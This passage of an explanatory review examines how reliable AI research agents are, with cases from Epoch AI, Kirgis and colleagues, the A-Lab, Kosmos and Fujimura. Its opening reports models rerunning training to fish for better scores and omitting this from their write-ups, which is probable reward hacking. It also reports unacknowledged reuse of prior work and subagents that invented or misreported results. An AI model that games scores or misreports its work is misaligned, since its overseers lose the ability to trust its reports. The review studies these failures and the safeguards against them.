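The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they cannot tell how much was deliberate and how much was confusion. Both write-ups also described the new techniques at length but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

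Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO but did not mention SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

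The test used a single human method, and such results quickly become outdated. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. But five models still fell short of the target in a test from the same month, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026). This test gave agents 12 hours on each of 25 machine-learning problems and let them design their own experiments and measures of success.

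### Two questions that people had already answered

A benchmark score is little help in judging the quality of a research paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore turned to researchers who had already spent months on the questions the agents would be given. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers. The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and access to GPUs.

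One question was how the "personas" a language model can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is getting data unlike what it has seen before. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a leading conference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The persona paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

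The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and recognized them as similar to their own first attempts.

The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. One had planned 42 hours of exploration for the persona question but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected six approaches to the detector within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show this. An agent working in Lean could not have made the same mistake, because a failed search for a proof leaves the question open, and the agent would have had to prove that the detector was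 impossible.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer. In fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started over with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

The agents were mostly honest about their failures. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no significant reward hacking. In the persona project, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned its main claim. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

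GPT-5.6 Sol also tried the detector question. It registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result, with no sign of the fishing that Epoch AI found in the same model. The model may have behaved differently because Epoch AI had asked for a higher score, while Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a paper, which could be about a failure. A single run of each task cannot establish this, but it is worth testing because whoever writes the mandate decides which to ask for.

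Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions. Their reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Anonymous peer review would avoid some of that bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

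Papers are also cheap to produce with an agent, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) reported all four of their attempts to produce a machine-learning paper autonomously. Three failed before producing a paper to submit. Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI as first author, accepted the fourth. Someone who heard only about the fourth would greatly overestimate the system.

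### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. Its developers gave it 58 target compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable, and its software planned the experiments and interpreted the results. According to the original abstract of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, published in *Nature* in November 2023, the lab made 41 novel compounds in 17 days.

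The evidence came from X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software can compare this pattern with the one expected for the target. But different arrangements can produce very similar peaks. For example, a predicted compound might have two metals in strictly alternating positions, while a known compound has the same two metals mixed at random.

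Other scientists questioned whether the diffraction patterns really identified the compounds and whether the compounds were new. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded to both concerns in an *Author Correction*. According to the correction, people rechecked the patterns by hand, referees reviewed their work, and the software's conclusion was confirmed for 36 of the 40 reported successes. They could not settle the other four, which no longer count as successes. "Novel" had meant new to the platform that predicted the compounds, not necessarily new to science. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

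The software's identifications held up fairly well, as the people who checked them confirmed 90%. But the checkers used patterns the A-Lab had already recorded, so they repeated only the analysis and not the experiment. A stronger test would be for another laboratory to make the compounds again and examine them by a second method.

The claim of novelty held up much less well, for much the same reason as OpenAI's Erdős claims of October 2025. In both cases, people assumed that something missing from one database was new to science. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats the correction as a warning that people still have to check how an autonomous laboratory identifies its products, search databases for duplicates, and examine every claim of novelty.

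### What experts could confirm in Kosmos's reports

In biology, agents often work on data that other people have collected. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the company Edison Scientific that takes a dataset and a broad objective from a scientist, then chooses its own hypotheses. The system works for up to 12 hours and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code and reads an average of 1,500 papers per run. Every statement in its final reports cites either a paper or an analysis.

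To test these reports, experts tried to confirm 102 statements from three of them. The experts had to run their own analysis or find their own sources, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages that Mitchener and colleagues give.

| Type of statement | Confirmed |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
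| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All statements | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Kosmos was least reliable when interpreting its results. The sample had only 19 interpretations, so their true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. A discovery usually requires all three kinds of statement. If a conclusion rests on one of each and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 41%.

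In one of Kosmos's projects, a sound analysis led to an interpretation that went too far. Researchers wanted to know which chemical changes might explain why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. Kosmos got their measurements but not their conclusions. Like the researchers, it found that cooled brains seemed to recycle nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Nine of the 15 most changed substances were the same in both analyses, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical.

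Kosmos then ruled out another explanation, that the brain was making more nucleotides from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making or using it, so they could not support that conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues point out this mistake themselves. Rerunning the code would not have revealed it, because the calculations were correct.

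The Kosmos paper highlights seven discoveries. Three match findings that people had already made, and four are new. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often Kosmos succeeds. Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months of their own work. This estimate measures effort, including effort spent on statements that turned out to be wrong.

### Letting the agent choose the question

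Kosmos starts from an objective supplied by a scientist. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol only a general area, described in one or two sentences. The agent proposed its own questions, chose one, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper. Earlier projects had often shown only their best output, so Fujimura reported every run of the final system. The five runs generated 77 candidate questions, and each run produced a complete paper.

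During development, the agents' choices followed small details of the instructions. When Fujimura described the intended readers as future AI research agents, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed questions mostly about language models and research practice. In another run, the instructions limited storage and computing, and seven of GPT-6.1 Sol's 15 candidates concerned compression, storage or caching. The agent seemed to take its topics from its own working conditions. These were not controlled comparisons, because Fujimura often changed several things at once, but they suggest that someone who gives an agent a free choice of problem may unintentionally choose the topic for it.

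For each paper, a Claude model reran the study from its records and reviewed it. The model could recompute the numbers every time, but it found problems of interpretation in the first drafts, which the agent then fixed. AI reviewers from two other model families judged the final papers to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop. No human experts graded the papers, so their scientific value is still uncertain, and how Kirgis and colleagues' agents fared with human experts is a reason for some caution.

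Larger groups of agents have also worked under broad mandates in physics and chemistry. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' work they had checked, but they expected a full review to take months. The agents' work was mainly theoretical, and nobody had carried out the laboratory experiments they proposed in one field.

### How the errors compare with those in mathematics

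Most of the errors in these cases have a close relative in mathematics.

| Error | Example in mathematics | Example in empirical research | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is false | The 137 flawed answers from Aletheia | Fable 5's gain from repeated runs | A proof checker; in empirical work, new runs or experiments |
| The claim goes beyond the result | Announcing #124 as solved after a proof of the easier version | Concluding from a few failures that no detector could exist | Someone who compares the claim with the evidence |
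| A known result appears as new | The October 2025 Erdős claims | GPT-6 Astra's unacknowledged use of SDPO | A search of the literature |
| Correct work answers a different question | A valid proof of a mistranslated statement | Kosmos's conclusion about how fast the brain makes nucleotides | A vetted statement; in empirical work, an experiment that separates the explanations |

A proof checker removes nearly all false results in formal mathematics, whereas running more experiments in empirical research only makes them less common. Known results that look new are about equally hard to catch in both fields.

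Mathematicians can vet a statement before anyone proves it. Scientists can do something partly similar by writing down the competing explanations in advance, along with the measurement that would distinguish them. If someone had done this for the mouse brain dataset, they would probably have noticed that it contained no measurement of rates.

### Which checks researchers have tried on agents

Held-out data, which the agent cannot use while developing its method, is the easiest safeguard to add. Anthropic (2026) used this safeguard with agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, such as deception and excessive flattery. The agents tried to raise scores on a set of safety tests without making the models less capable. The researchers then tested the best methods on a different benchmark and in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behavior. The methods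 still worked, even on models more than four times larger, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

Agents can therefore find real improvements by optimizing a score, at least when the score measures something useful and the result is then tested separately. Testing on held-out data shows whether a method has merely adapted to one benchmark, but it doesn't help if the benchmark and the held-out data both fail to detect the same problem.

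If the score is too noisy, agents can discard even good ideas. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) used six models and over 10 million model calls to study seven systems in which agents improve their own prompts, skills and memories. The agents proposed helpful changes, but keeping the higher-scoring changes was no better than chance at separating helpful ones from harmful ones.

More runs would help, but the compute they require soon adds up. Suppose scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a change raises the true average score by 2 points. To make the expected difference twice its standard error, the agent needs 18 runs with the change and 18 without. An agent that tries hundreds of changes can rarely do that many runs for each one.

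The evidence for replication is more direct. *CONFIRM* (2026) presents a system that restricts which findings an agent may report from brain scans. A finding has to appear again in separate data, hold up under alternative analyses, and pass a check for confounders, which are other factors that could explain it. For example, if most patients were scanned on one machine and most healthy volunteers on another, a difference between the machines could look like a difference between the brains.

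The developers removed these requirements one at a time. Without replication, the system's rate of support for claims that the literature does not back rose by 26 percentage points. Without the check for confounders, its rate of support for deliberately flawed claims rose by 24 percentage points. That check covers only measured factors, so it would miss an unrecorded difference between the two groups.

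Replication in a laboratory is slower, but robots can do some of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a robot scientist called Eve tested published claims about breast cancer, using two experimental teams and different cell lines. The tests gave significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable, meaning the result was the same under essentially the same conditions, but gave such evidence for only 22 when conditions changed. People had made these claims, so the figures don't measure the reliability of AI agents. But they suggest that an agent that repeats its own experiment on its own equipment still has to do the harder test of whether the result holds under different conditions.

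The effect of preregistration on agents is less clear. Fujimura's agent had to record its plans before each experiment, and the AI reviewer checked that the plans came first. GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses when it worked on the detector question. Neither study repeated the task without preregistration, so neither measured how much it helped. Fujimura had also preregistered the evaluation of the system but, after seeing three of the later results, decided to count the pilot run and disclosed the change.

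Epoch AI's task would suit a direct test of preregistration. Half of the agents would have to declare in advance how many final training runs they would make, and report all of them. Epoch AI would then train new models with every agent's method and compare the new scores with the scores the agents claimed. If preregistration works, the gap should be smaller for the agents that preregistered.

Epoch AI's researchers found the reruns by reading the logs, and Sol's write-up would never have revealed them. Fujimura cites a study in which reviewers detected data leaks, misused measures and selective reporting far more effectively from logs and code than from the finished paper. Outsiders often cannot make such checks. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys 24 autonomous research systems, of which 83% come with their code but only 38% come with the random seeds or execution records needed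 to retrace a run. Only 38% have a stated method for checking that a result is new. A third do not disclose how many attempts the system made and how the developers chose which to report.
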